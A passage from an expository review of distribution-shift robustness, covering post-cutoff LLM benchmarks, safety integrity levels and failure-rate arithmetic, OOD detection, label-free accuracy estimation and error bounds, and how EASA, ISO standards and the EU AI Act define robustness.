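The first step is convincing for missing facts. It is weaker for calculation, where the evidence is mainly that networks trained by standard methods have failed, and better training may change that. Wang and colleagues admit that their formal version of the second step is "tautological by design", since adding resources can only add to what a system can do. They answer the objection that larger models will solve the problem by arguing that scale can't supply facts that did not exist during training. They concede that search and tools introduce new errors, and they withdraw an earlier claim that the agentic approach includes everything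 adjusting the model can achieve.

For measurement, Wang and colleagues mainly recommend testing whole systems as well as models, and labeling each test input with the training stage it departs from. Testing whole systems makes sense when people will use a model together with a search engine. The labels are harder to provide because they require knowledge of undisclosed training data. Wang and colleagues say that an agentic system needs only a usable signal that it is handling an input badly. That signal may be enough to trigger a search, but using it to define a test set would be circular, since the test is supposed to measure how well the system handles those inputs.

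### Shifts with a known starting point

When pretraining data is undisclosed, researchers can define the shift relative to the fine-tuning data, as Boglioni and colleagues did. SNLI then provides an ID test set, so the accuracy drop has a clear meaning. But a model fine-tuned on only 128 SNLI examples must get most of its ability from pretraining. The other test sets are "OOD" only relative to this small last stage of training, and pretraining may already have covered them well.

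Another option is to train a small model from scratch on a known collection of text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a set of generated children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes. It then adds typos, which are almost certainly new to the model, and controls the size of the shift by changing how many words contain one. The experiment is well controlled, but it does not measure the large models that people use.

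### Tests dated after training

To test large models, researchers increasingly use questions from after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. A fall in accuracy at the cutoff could mean that the model had seen the older questions, that it lacks newer facts, or that the newer questions are harder. The best studies include a comparison that helps rule out the last explanation.

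*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares language models' forecasts on questions resolved before and after their knowledge cutoffs. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions, despite instructions to ignore what they knew, and 0.24 on the later ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two sets, so the later questions were hardly more difficult. The errors also jumped at each model's cutoff, in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The score of 0.11 mostly reflects knowledge of what happened, so it is not a fair in-distribution baseline for forecasting.

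*FinCutBench* (2026) uses older models to check whether later questions were harder in general. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on financial questions fell by 46.8 points between the first and last four months of the test period. The accuracy of older Qwen2.5 models fell by only 3.3 points on the same questions, so a general rise in difficulty does not seem to explain the other 43.5 points. This comparison would be less convincing if the older models knew little about any of the months, because their accuracy would then have had little room to fall.

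Results are much harder to interpret without such a comparison. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from a website where each puzzle's author confirms the answer. All nine models did worse on 56 puzzles from May and June 2026 than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Stated training cutoff | 2020 or earlier | May–June 2026 | Drop |
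|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | April 2026 or earlier | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | April 2026 or earlier | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 49.7% | 33.9% | 15.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24.5 |

The standard error of each drop is about 8 points, and only the drops of Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7 are more than twice that. Two of those three models have training cutoffs in June 2026, so the newest puzzles are no newer than their training data. Those two models' drops suggest that the newest puzzles may be harder, particularly for weaker models. But six of the nine models did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on older ones, so difficulty had not been rising steadily. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of exposure.

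Researchers can check in advance that the old and new questions are comparable. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which tests models on Linux kernel bugs, compares the bugs fixed before and after January 2025. The later set includes bugs in 83 percent of the kernel parts that had bugs in the earlier set, and very small fixes make up 42 percent of the earlier set and 47 percent of the later one. These similarities make a large change in difficulty less likely, though the size of a fix is only a rough guide to how hard the fix is to find.

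A recent date also does not guarantee a shift. A riddle written in June 2026 may be very similar to thousands of older riddles, so a test on it is closer to a fresh sample, like ImageNetV2. A question about a company's profits in June 2026 requires a fact that an earlier model could not have learned. A drop in accuracy on the riddles would have a different cause from a drop on the profit questions and would need a different remedy.

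Some new benchmarks avoid old questions. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test for AI agents, takes its tasks only from biomedical papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest stated cutoff among the eight models it tests. It excludes 95 candidate papers because earlier versions were already online. These rules are a strong safeguard against models having seen the papers, but without comparable older tasks, the benchmark can measure accuracy on new studies but not how much accuracy falls.

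## From a measured drop to a safety integrity level

Benchmarks measure how accurate a model is on particular sets of shifted data. Someone who certifies braking systems or aircraft needs to know how often a system will fail in use, and may require less than one failure in a million hours. Lohn's paper, the source of the complaint about terminology, is mainly about the gap between these two measures. He argues that the most celebrated AI systems fail far too often for certification even on in-distribution data, and that calling them "brittle" is misleading because their accuracy falls gradually as the data become less familiar.

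### The failure rates that standards tolerate

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade of required reliability. Engineers assign one to a function of a system, such as braking, according to the harm a failure could do. Lohn gives approximate failure rates per hour for the levels in four schemes:

| Failures per hour | Cars | Aircraft | Air traffic management | General standard (IEC 61508) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
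| $10^{-9}$ | | A | AL1 | |
| $10^{-8}$ | D | | | 4 |
| $10^{-7}$ | B, C | B | AL2 | 3 |
| $10^{-6}$ | A | | | 2 |
| $10^{-5}$ | | C | AL3 | 1 |
| $10^{-4}$ | | | AL4 | |
| $10^{-3}$ | | D | AL5 | |
| More than $10^{-3}$ | | E | AL6 | |

The letters run in opposite directions, so D is the strictest level for cars and A the strictest for aircraft. For systems that people use only occasionally, IEC 61508 counts failures per use instead:

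| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per use | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Lohn offers these rates only as a rough guide, since some standards decline to put a failure probability on software at all.

In the car industry, engineers grade how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how hard it is for someone to control. The highest grade on all three gives level D, and each step down on any one lowers the level by one. An airbag that inflates without cause is a level D failure, and the loss of both rear lights is level A. Developers can therefore change the required level by changing how people use the system. Keeping a self-driving car to sunny, dry places makes some dangerous situations rarer, and a driver who can take over makes them easier to control.

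### What image classifiers would have to achieve

In 2020, the best classifiers were between 85 and 90 percent accurate on ImageNet with one guess per image, and between 95 and 100 percent accurate with five. The best published accuracy with one guess has since risen to about 91 percent. An error rate of about 9 percent per image meets only the least strict safety integrity level for failures per use.

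The hourly levels are much further away. At ten images a second, a classifier processes 36,000 images an hour. To make no more than one mistake in a thousand hours, it needs an accuracy of

$$1-\frac{0.001}{36{,}000}\approx 0.99999997.$$

That would satisfy aircraft level D, and the loosest level for cars is a thousand times stricter. A classifier with 91 percent accuracy makes 3,240 mistakes an hour. Easier tasks reduce that number, but not enough, since even the 99.8 percent accuracy that a CLIP-based model reached on LAION-C's undistorted photographs would mean 72 mistakes an hour.

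This arithmetic treats every wrong label as a dangerous failure. A car that confuses two breeds of dog may still brake, and a system that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect them a tenth of a second later. Lohn concedes that one mistake in a million is "perhaps an unfair goal" for classifying such varied objects. He also notes that the levels apply to whole functions, so designers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts. For example, two independent level B components can together meet level D in a car. Still, the gap is more than six orders of magnitude, which is too large to dismiss as a matter of definition.

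### Testing the claim that accuracy falls gradually

To support his claim about unfamiliar data, Lohn altered 1,000 random ImageNet images in ten ways, each at ten strengths: three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, covering one large square, and covering many small patches. He tested five ImageNet networks (VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50) on these images without retraining them.

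Accuracy mostly declined over several steps, but the curves had different shapes. With Gaussian blur it fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large square covering the same share of the image. The networks also had different weaknesses. For instance, the two VGG networks performed well under changes in brightness, while InceptionV3 performed badly.

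Lohn concludes that the decline is "not so starkly different from humans", but no people labelled these images. He relies on an earlier study by other researchers, in which he says people did better than the networks on most alterations, though not always clearly. His own design also suggests a difference, because he stopped two of the noise types at milder strengths on the grounds that they were harder for the networks than for people. This makes those two curves look gentler than they otherwise would. The later comparison of people and models on LAION-C can't settle the question either, because it used different distortions.

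A gradual fall in average accuracy can also hide sudden failures. Suppose each image has one strength at which the network switches from right to wrong, and these switching points are spread evenly over the ten strengths. Average accuracy then falls by 10 points per step, although the network fails abruptly on every image. A certifier can't tell from the average curve how much warning a car would have as a street slowly gets darker.

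Whether a drop in accuracy looks "gradual" also depends on the scale of the graph. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, a fall from 99.9 to 95 percent looks mild, but it multiplies the number of failures by 50.

### Bands of unfamiliarity

A certifier has to know how often the system will encounter each degree of shift, whether the decline is steep or gentle. Lohn suggests adding a new kind of safety level for OOD performance, with bands such as in-distribution, near-distribution, somewhat OOD, far OOD and very far OOD. Certifiers would estimate how often inputs from each band will occur and set a maximum failure rate for each. He doubts that a mathematical distance between distributions is the best way to define the bands, and thinks certifiers may have to use qualitative descriptions, as they do for severity and control in cars.

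If band $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of the inputs and the system fails on a fraction $e_k$ of them, the overall failure rate is

$$\sum_k w_k e_k.$$

Here is an invented example with three bands. In the last column, inputs from the outermost band have become twice as common.

| Band | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Contribution | Contribution after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 95% | 1% | 0.95% | 0.94% |
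| Somewhat OOD | 4% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Very far OOD | 1% | 40% | 0.40% | 0.80% |
| **All inputs** | | | **1.55%** | **1.94%** |

One percent of inputs account for about a quarter of the failures. If inputs of that kind increase to two percent, the overall failure rate rises by about a quarter, even though the model has not changed.

A single pooled accuracy of 98.45 percent would not show this. Another system that failed on 1.55 percent of the inputs in every band would have the same pooled accuracy. If very far OOD inputs rose to 10 percent of the total, that system's failure rate would stay the same, but the failure rate of the system in the table would more than triple, to 5.06 percent. The pooled figure also depends on how the testers mixed their data. If they used equal numbers of images from each band, the system in the table would have a failure rate of 15.3 percent. Benchmarks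 can at best supply the failure rate for each band, so the share of inputs in each band has to come from observing the conditions of use.

The bands matter for redundancy too. Suppose a designer installs two systems like the one in the table, and the function fails only if both do. If their failures were completely independent, this would happen on $0.0155^2$, or 0.024 percent, of inputs. But fog or an unfamiliar road is likely to affect both. If their failures are independent only within each band, the rate is

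$$0.95\times0.01^2+0.04\times0.05^2+0.01\times0.40^2\approx0.18\%,$$

more than seven times as high. Nine tenths of these joint failures come from the outermost band.

Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) give the US Department of Defense similar advice in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*. They recommend plotting error against the distance between the test and training data, and allowing lower accuracy on data that are very different. They prefer a model whose error stays below a set threshold over a greater distance, even if it makes a few more mistakes on familiar data. That preference is reasonable only if distant inputs are common enough. In the example, a model with failure rates of 2, 4 and 10 percent would be much steadier, but its overall failure rate would be 2.16 percent. It is the better choice only if very far OOD inputs exceed about 3 percent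 of the total.

### How many trials a low failure rate demands

Testers need many trials to show that a failure rate is low. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below $p$, testers need about $3/p$ trials without a failure, enough to bring this probability down to 5 percent.

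| Claimed maximum failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (level 2 per use) | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 (level 3 per use) | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 (level 4 per use) | 29,956 |
| 1 in 36 million (ten images a second, one mistake per thousand hours) | About 108 million |

A single failure raises the requirement to about $4.7/p$ trials. Processing the 108 million images at ten a second would take 3,000 hours. By the same reasoning, the strictest level for cars would require 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years for one vehicle.

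These numbers are optimistic. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so 108 million frames provide far less evidence than 108 million separate scenes. The reference labels also have to be more reliable than the system. Many ImageNet photographs have several valid labels, so the dataset would not support a claim of one mistake in 10,000.

The trials must also come from the right band. If very far OOD inputs make up 1 percent of the total, testers who sample at random need about 30,000 inputs to collect 299 of them. Lohn suggests supplementing real examples with artificial ones. This reduces the number of real inputs needed, but it assumes that the system fails as often on synthetic shifts as on natural ones, and the results on synthetic and real blur cast doubt on that assumption.

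### When detecting unfamiliar inputs helps

Designers can also try to stop a system from acting on inputs it is likely to get wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for this. It starts from the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. A useful detector should flag inputs outside that domain, as well as inputs inside it that the model has not learned. For a traffic-sign reader built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned it because the training set had so few examples.

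When an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags an input, the system can call a person or switch to a safer mode with reduced performance. Hodge and colleagues want developers to set measurable targets for the detector, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, because a requirement for "a robust OOD detector" is too vague to test.

The value of a detector depends on how often the fallback fails. In the example with three bands, suppose a perfect detector passes all the OOD inputs to a fallback that fails on a fraction $r$ of them. The overall failure rate is then $0.95\%+5\%\times r$. The model itself fails on 12 percent of these inputs, which gives a total of 1.55 percent, so any fallback that fails less often lowers the total. If a person takes over and fails on 2 percent of them, the total falls to 1.05 percent.

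Nothing changes for a system with no fallback, because it must still act. Lohn's example is a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger. The car must either swerve or stay in its lane, however strange the scene. Some military systems that operate without communications have the same problem, as do cyber defences that act too fast for people to intervene. A camera system might leave the decision to radar and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor), but the car then relies on fewer components.

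Lohn concludes that detection becomes less valuable as automation increases. Hodge and colleagues call it crucial for highly autonomous systems because these systems meet more unexpected situations. Both are right about some systems. A delivery robot that can stop has a safe fallback without human help, but an aircraft about to land may not.

Even a perfect detector with a perfect fallback would leave the in-distribution failures, which are 61 percent of all failures in the example. It would also reject many inputs unnecessarily, since the model would have got 88 percent of the rejected inputs right. Guérin and colleagues found both problems in an experiment with two network designs and 27 shifted datasets. They simulated a perfect detector by rejecting every image known to be out-of-distribution. When the shifted images showed new classes, the simulated detector typically still missed more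 than 7 percent of the networks' mistakes, all of them on in-distribution images. It missed a larger share when the images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker, and many of the images it rejected were ones the networks had classified correctly.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Measuring the failure rate in a band requires correct labels for its inputs, and a developer entering a new hospital or city may have none. Researchers have proposed ways to predict accuracy from unlabelled data. One method uses labelled ID data to choose a confidence threshold, then takes the share of new inputs with confidence above that threshold as the predicted accuracy.

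Another method uses agreement between models. On many shifts that show accuracy on the line, the ID and OOD rates at which pairs of models give the same answer follow nearly the same line as accuracy. Researchers can measure agreement without labels, so they can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy.

*ODP-Bench* compares ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it reports the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the true accuracies of a set of models, and counts a method as effective if the correlation exceeds 0.7.

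| Shifted dataset | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, worst subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods work well on corrupted images, which earlier studies had used most, but many fail on natural shifts and on subgroups. On Camelyon17 and the chest X-rays, models ranked higher by agreement tended to be less accurate. The cause may be spurious correlations like the one in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Most blond people in its training set are women, so models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label blond men as not blond. High confidence then doesn't indicate accuracy, and models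 that learn the same spurious correlation agree on wrong answers.

Even a rank correlation of 1 between predicted and actual accuracy would not be enough for certification, which requires an estimate of the model's failure rate. If three models have accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent, a method that predicts 60, 50 and 40 percent ranks them perfectly, which is useful for choosing a model, but it overestimates each failure rate by 30 percentage points.

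*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods are unreliable because they take all their evidence from the model under test. It proposes adding guidance from a large general-purpose model. This may help when the two models make different mistakes, but checking whether they do requires labels.

### Bounds and their assumptions

A certifier would prefer a guaranteed upper limit on the error to an estimate. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) derive such a limit from unlabelled data, though they stress that none is possible without assumptions.

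Let $d_P(f,g)$ be the rate at which two classifiers $f$ and $g$ disagree on the training distribution $P$, and $d_Q(f,g)$ the rate on the new distribution $Q$. A model's error is its disagreement with the true labelling rule $y^*$, so

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f)=\mathrm{err}_P(f)+\bigl[d_Q(f,y^*)-d_P(f,y^*)\bigr].$$

The bracket is unknown because it requires labels from $Q$. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second classifier $g$, the critic, to agree with $f$ on $P$ and disagree with it on $Q$ as much as possible. They assume that the true labels do not produce a larger gap than the critic does. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error then satisfies

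$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f)\le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_P(f)+\hat d_Q(f,g)-\hat d_P(f,g)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}},$$

where hats mark rates measured on samples of $n_P$ and $n_Q$ inputs. Suppose a model has 5 percent error on $P$, and the critic disagrees with it on 2 percent of the images from $P$ and 22 percent of those from $Q$. With 10,000 images in each sample and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is $5+22-2+3.4=28.4$ percent.

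Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets. The table leaves out models trained to make the two domains look alike. A prediction is "safe" if the true error was no higher than predicted.

| Method | Average distance from true error | Safe predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Bound, critic uses internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Bound, critic uses final class scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
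| Same, without the square-root term | 8.3 points | 75.6% |

The threshold method's estimates are closer on average but too optimistic for 70 percent of the shifts. The bounds are much safer, but they are so conservative that they might rule out a good model.

Their main weakness is the assumption about the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, making this assumption is equivalent to assuming that the bound holds. They argue that it is reasonable because the true labels are not chosen to make a particular model look wrong, whereas the critic is trained to do this, so even a simple critic should usually find a larger gap. But they expected the assumption to fail more often for models trained to hide the differences between domains, and for these only 75 percent of the predictions based on class scores were safe. *ODD* (2025), which adapts the bound to domains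 that overlap, adds a term for differences between the two domains' labelling rules. The original bound is the special case in which the rules are the same, so it gives no protection against concept shift.

The limit also depends on finding the critic that disagrees most. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two classes, the original training objective can fail to find this critic even with unlimited data, which makes the limit too low. Their own objective found a larger gap in almost 80 percent of 130 combinations of shifts and models. With either objective, however, the true error exceeded the limit more often than the guarantee allows when $\delta$ was very small, as a certifier of critical systems would want it to be.

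Sample size is an obstacle even if every assumption holds. With equal sample sizes and $\delta=0.01$, reducing the square-root term to 0.001 takes about 11.5 million images from each distribution. The bound is useful as a warning that a model may perform badly on new data, but it is far from sufficient to certify that a model meets a strict safety level.

### Scoring quality and stability separately

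Labels are easier to get when the task is to predict where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go next, because a recording of the traffic shows where they went. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) uses about 45,000 recorded scenarios from Waymo, a self-driving car company, to test such predictions. It divides the scenarios in three ways, each time keeping an unusual part for testing. One test set has the scenarios most relevant to the safety of the self-driving car, and another has unusual road layouts. The third has scenes crowded with road users who don't affect the car, and the paper removes those road users to see whether the predictions change.

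They score each model $p$ against a reference model $r$. If $m$ is an error measure, such as the distance between the predicted and actual end of a path, the score for one way of dividing the data is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{seen}}(r)}{m_{\text{seen}}(p)}\cdot\frac{m_{\text{unseen}}(r)}{m_{\text{unseen}}(p)}},$$

averaged over a set $\mathcal M$ of five measures. "Seen" scenarios resemble the training data and "unseen" ones are the unusual part. For the quality score, the reference is a naive model that knows only the self-driving car's own past path. For the stability score, it is the same model trained and tested on a random division of the data. Higher is better for both.

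The first two columns of the table below give scores averaged over the three shifts. The other columns show how often, under the safety-relevant shift, a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

| Model | Quality | Stability | Near-collisions, seen | Near-collisions, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 2.2% | 3.2% |
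| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 5.5% | 7.0% |

Navarro and colleagues describe the two rankings as nearly inverse, and eight of the ten pairs of models do change order between them. The naive model is the most stable because it had little accuracy to lose.

The stability score can still hide a drop. Wayformer scores 1.03 on the safety-relevant shift, which suggests that it lost nothing, but its error at the end of the path rose from 2.11 metres on seen scenarios to 2.36 on unseen ones. The score exceeds 1 because the seen scenarios were easier than a random sample, and the formula combines both halves. Navarro and colleagues note that choosing a reference model is difficult, since a very weak one makes the differences between good models less informative. They trained each model only once per division, so some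 smaller differences may be due to chance.

The near-collision rates can be used directly in the calculation with bands. The unseen part makes up 15 percent of the scenarios, so Wayformer's overall rate is $0.85\times5.2+0.15\times6.6$, or about 5.4 percent, and AutoBot's is about 2.4 percent. If these safety-relevant scenarios became twice as common, the rates would rise to only 5.6 and 2.5 percent. AutoBot has the worst stability score, but by this measure it is safer than Wayformer with either mix. However, its predicted paths in the unseen scenarios are off by about 3.6 metres on average, compared with 0.9 for Wayformer, so a certifier would first have to decide which of these errors counts as a failure.

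## How standards and law define robustness

Companies that want approval for an AI system in Europe have to work with several official definitions of robustness. The main ones come from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), ISO's documents for road vehicles, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act. None sets a minimum out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy or a maximum accuracy drop, so companies mostly choose their own targets and have to justify them.

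| Text | Minimum OOD accuracy | Limit on the accuracy drop | Stated operating conditions | Separate ID and OOD results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (neural networks) | None | None, though one method measures the drop | Left to the user | Needed for that method |
| EASA concept paper (aviation) | None | None under distribution shift | Required, as an operational design domain | Separate tests, but no required comparison |
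| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | None | None | Required | Left to the manufacturer's safety argument |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None | None | Intended purpose | Not required, but results for relevant groups are |

### "Any circumstances" and "all foreseeable conditions"

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 is a technical report on assessing neural networks. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) summarises its definition of robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No useful system could meet this definition if it is taken literally, because no model has a small error under every possible distribution. Like the accuracy drop, the definition concerns whether performance stays level, regardless of how good it is.

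The ISO/IEC report covers three kinds of method. Statistical methods count a network as robust if its performance falls only a limited amount below its performance on an unaltered reference set, so they require both ID and OOD performance figures. Formal methods prove that a network behaves as required, but only under restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgement.

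EASA uses almost the same definition in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper on systems that assist people or work in a team with them. But it replaces "any circumstances" with "all foreseeable conditions", which engineers could in principle list. It divides robustness into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions, such as rare weather, attacks and OOD data.

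EASA uses "generalisation" to mean doing well on unseen data "from the same distribution as the training data set", whereas researchers use "OOD generalisation" to mean doing well on data from a different distribution. A manufacturer that has measured only in-distribution accuracy could therefore truthfully tell EASA that its network generalises well.

### What EASA expects from manufacturers

The concept paper is not binding, but it shows manufacturers what EASA is likely to expect. It includes these objectives for a trained model:

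- Measure its performance on an independent test set.
- Give a numerical bound on how much worse it will do in operation than in development.
- Check that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not change its output much anywhere in the operational design domain (ODD).
- Test it in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog, with additional sets of OOD and adversarial cases.

Manufacturers set their own acceptable levels for robustness and stability. The last objective comes closest to requiring an out-of-distribution (OOD) result, but EASA does not specify which shifts to test or how accurate the model must be, and it does not require manufacturers to compare that result with the one from the ordinary test set.

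The numerical bound looks like a limit on the accuracy drop. EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory, in which the gap $G$ between the training error and the expected error in operation satisfies

$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a rule the model could learn. With $d=1{,}000$, a million examples and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 8.7 percentage points. A large neural network can have a VC dimension of a million or more. With $d=1{,}000{,}000$, even 100 million examples give a bound of 23 points, which is too loose to be much use in aviation. EASA acknowledges this problem and suggests calculating a bound from a large test set instead.

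Both kinds of bound assume that the data in operation come from the same distribution as the data used to calculate the bound, so they limit the error due to a finite sample but do not protect against distribution shift. A network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway in every image would still pass the stability check, because small disturbances would not change its answer.

EASA has since begun to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so it connects Article 15 to aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised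 learning, and EASA planned a second in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was moving toward such domain-specific requirements.

### Inside the operational design domain, outside the training distribution

Engineers choose the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), but the training distribution depends on what data they managed to collect, so the ODD can include conditions missing from the training data or exclude some that are in it.

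Suppose a camera system helps pilots find the runway. Its operational design domain (ODD) is daylight landings with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. The developers trained it on day and night images from 40 airports, but none of the images showed snow.

| New image | Inside the ODD | Similar to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Dry runway by day | Yes | Yes |
| Snow-covered runway by day | Yes | No |
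| Dry runway at night | No | Yes |
| Snow-covered runway at night | No | No |

The snow-covered runway by day is the dangerous case because the system is supposed to handle it but may never have learned how. A random hold-out set from the developers' images would miss this problem because it would contain no snow. It would also include night images, which do not matter for approval. To measure accuracy in the ODD, the developers would have to build a test set from the ODD's conditions, which is why EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD.

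Conditions can also occur more or less often in operation than in the training data. A system that does worse in haze will be less accurate at an airport with more haze than the training data, even if every image is inside the operational design domain (ODD). EASA's definition covers this case because its ODD includes the distribution of each parameter as well as its range. The common definition for cars, from the engineering society SAE, is broader. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes it as the operating conditions in which a system "is specifically designed to function", including restrictions on place, environment and time of day.

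Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch also point out that an ODD describes the world, while a network receives pixels or other sensor readings. As a camera ages, its images can drift away from the training data even if the roads and weather stay the same. The world can also change. Many datasets for detecting road users contain no electric scooters, so a network trained on these datasets would generally label a scooter rider as a pedestrian. A city-driving ODD written before scooters appeared might not exclude them.

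Engineers cannot list every relevant condition, because the list would never end. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that fall inside an ODD as written but would fall outside it if the developers had included another parameter. In the runway example, the developers could respond to snow by collecting snowy images or by excluding snow from the ODD. Excluding snow makes the system safer without making the network more accurate, but pilots can use the system less often.

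A related problem is that testing pairs of conditions can miss larger combinations. EASA wants performance results that cover every pair of ODD parameters. A test could include snow with low sun, snow with a short runway, and low sun with a short runway, but never all three at once. Ten parameters divided into five ranges each give 1,125 pairs of ranges from different parameters, but almost 9.8 million combinations of all ten. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) asks whether a new combination of familiar features should count as OOD even if the model handles it well. He suggests removing some combinations from the training data and testing the model on them, which measures their effect directly whether or not they count as OOD.

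Developers have some freedom in how finely they describe an ODD. EASA gives them no further guidance on the concept, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a procedure for defining one. Applied to a collision-avoidance system, the procedure produced a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same use. Two manufacturers could therefore report accuracy "across the ODD" for the same kind of system and mean different sets of conditions.

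### Road vehicles and the link from error to hazard

For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but is not good enough at its task. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Neither sets a general accuracy target. Manufacturers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable for each function and its conditions.

Abrecht and colleagues say that their way of organising such arguments, which follows ISO 21448, helped inspire ISO/PAS 8800. They trace how a weakness in a network can lead to a hazard. For example, a network that was not trained on a certain kind of stop sign may mislabel one, and the car may then fail to stop. But if the network labels it as another sign that also requires stopping, the car still behaves correctly.

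Confusing two parking signs would lower out-of-distribution accuracy by the same amount as missing a stop sign. Ordinary training and testing usually weight every error equally, whereas safety engineers multiply how often a situation occurs by how much harm it could do. A network that loses ten points by confusing parking signs may therefore be safer than one that loses a single point by missing stop signs. The accuracy drop is useful evidence in a safety argument only if the manufacturer also reports which errors caused it.

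ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to monitor vehicles on the road for new risks. Showing that this risk is acceptable is closer to what a certifier needs than reporting accuracy on one shifted dataset, but it is much harder, since nobody can sample directly from scenarios that nobody has thought of. Monitoring can reveal such scenarios, but only after vehicles have encountered them.

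### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, education and law enforcement, as well as some products that already need outside safety checks. The data a system receives will change during its life, so the duty to perform consistently is the closest the Act comes to limiting the drop in accuracy under distribution shift. But the Act does not state how large a change in performance is acceptable.

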